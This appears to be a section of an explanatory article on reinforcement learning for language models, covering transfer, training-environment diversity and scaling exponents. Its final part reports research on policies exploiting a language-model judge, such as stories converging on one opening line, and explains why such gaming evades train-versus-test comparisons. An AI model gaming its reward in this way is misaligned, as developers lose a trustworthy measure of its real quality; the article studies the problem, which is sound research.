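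Small models can transfer what they learn, at least between similar tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. The best run raised average accuracy from 9.2% to 35.2% across seven sets of questions, though the model had trained on only one of them. All seven sets required the same basic skill, so this transfer is much easier than transfer from maths to law.

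### More kinds of training task

Training on a wider range of tasks improves transfer more consistently than increasing model size. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments, each of which generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. A program checks each answer. When the model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems it currently receives in an environment, harder ones are added. This keeps most problems from being so easy or so hard that every answer earns the same reward.

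They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others, with 50 problems from each. Every model did better on the unseen environments as the number of training environments grew. A larger supply of problems cannot explain the improvement, since even one environment can generate unlimited problems. An environment here resembles a whole Procgen game, and its problems resemble the game's levels, thousands of which are needed in some games to close the gap between training and test performance.

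The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because three of the four models had 1.5 billion parameters, one had 7 billion, and their earlier training differed. But it shows that more varied training environments can help a model that has stopped improving on its existing data. Training one of the smaller models on all 400 environments raised its average score on six maths, coding and logic tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training added only 0.49 points with more than three times the compute.

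He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the benefit of variety changes with size. They trained Qwen3 models to use tools, such as a program that runs Python code, and separately varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts at each task. For each, they fitted the formula

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, and L∞ is the part of L that remains however large D becomes. A larger α means a greater benefit from each doubling of D. The table gives α for maths and coding tasks.

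| Parameters | More environments | More tasks | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 8 billion | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 14 billion | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Doubling the number of environments removes about 23% of the reducible part of L for the smallest model and 26% for the largest. The estimates for environments have uncertainties of 0.03 to 0.04, so this trend is weak. On web-browsing tasks, α was 0.43 with 4 billion parameters and 0.46 with 14 billion, again with overlapping uncertainties. Larger models showed no sign of needing less variety. This fits the Adaptive Agents Team's finding that a larger pool of tasks helped its larger network more.

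The kind of variety in the training environments also matters. In one software-engineering experiment, He and colleagues kept the number of environments at 64 but replaced 64 variants of one code repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories. Success on unseen repositories rose from 18.0% to 26.1%. Varying only the random seed or starting state, and not the tools or rules, gave an α of just 0.07.

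### When the reward itself is wrong

Creative writing has no answer that a program can check, so developers often use another language model as a judge. A policy can then learn to produce what the judge prefers without writing better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using Qwen3 policies of 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, a judge with 4 billion parameters chose between them, and training made the preferred story more likely.

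A separate judge model with 32 billion parameters rated stories written for a fixed set of other prompts. The researchers had trained it to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, and its predictions were correct 79% of the time.

The effect of policy size depended on the judge used in training. When the training judge gave only a verdict, larger policies received higher ratings from the separate judge. When the training judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy still reached the highest peak rating, but its ratings began to fall after about 130 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked at about step 460, near the end of the recorded run.

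Memorising prompts probably did not cause the early decline. The main training set had about 90,000 prompts, and the largest policy had received only about 25,000 by step 130, so it had probably seen few prompts more than once. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they did not identify the mechanism.

Exploiting a flawed reward differs from memorising training environments because the exploit can generalise. If a judge gives higher scores to responses with a certain kind of opening, a policy can use that opening for every new prompt. Its score from the same judge will then rise on unseen prompts too, so the usual comparison of training and test scores will not reveal the problem.

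| What the policy learned | Training judge, old prompts | Training judge, new prompts | Reliable separate judge, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| To write better | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| To memorise good answers | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| To exploit the judge | Rises | Rises | Little change or falls |

A reliable separate judge is hard to find. In one setting where the policy and the verdict-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line at its highest-rated point in training, yet the separate judge rated them highly. A third, much larger model also compared the best stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to an even split to confirm the separate judge's preference.
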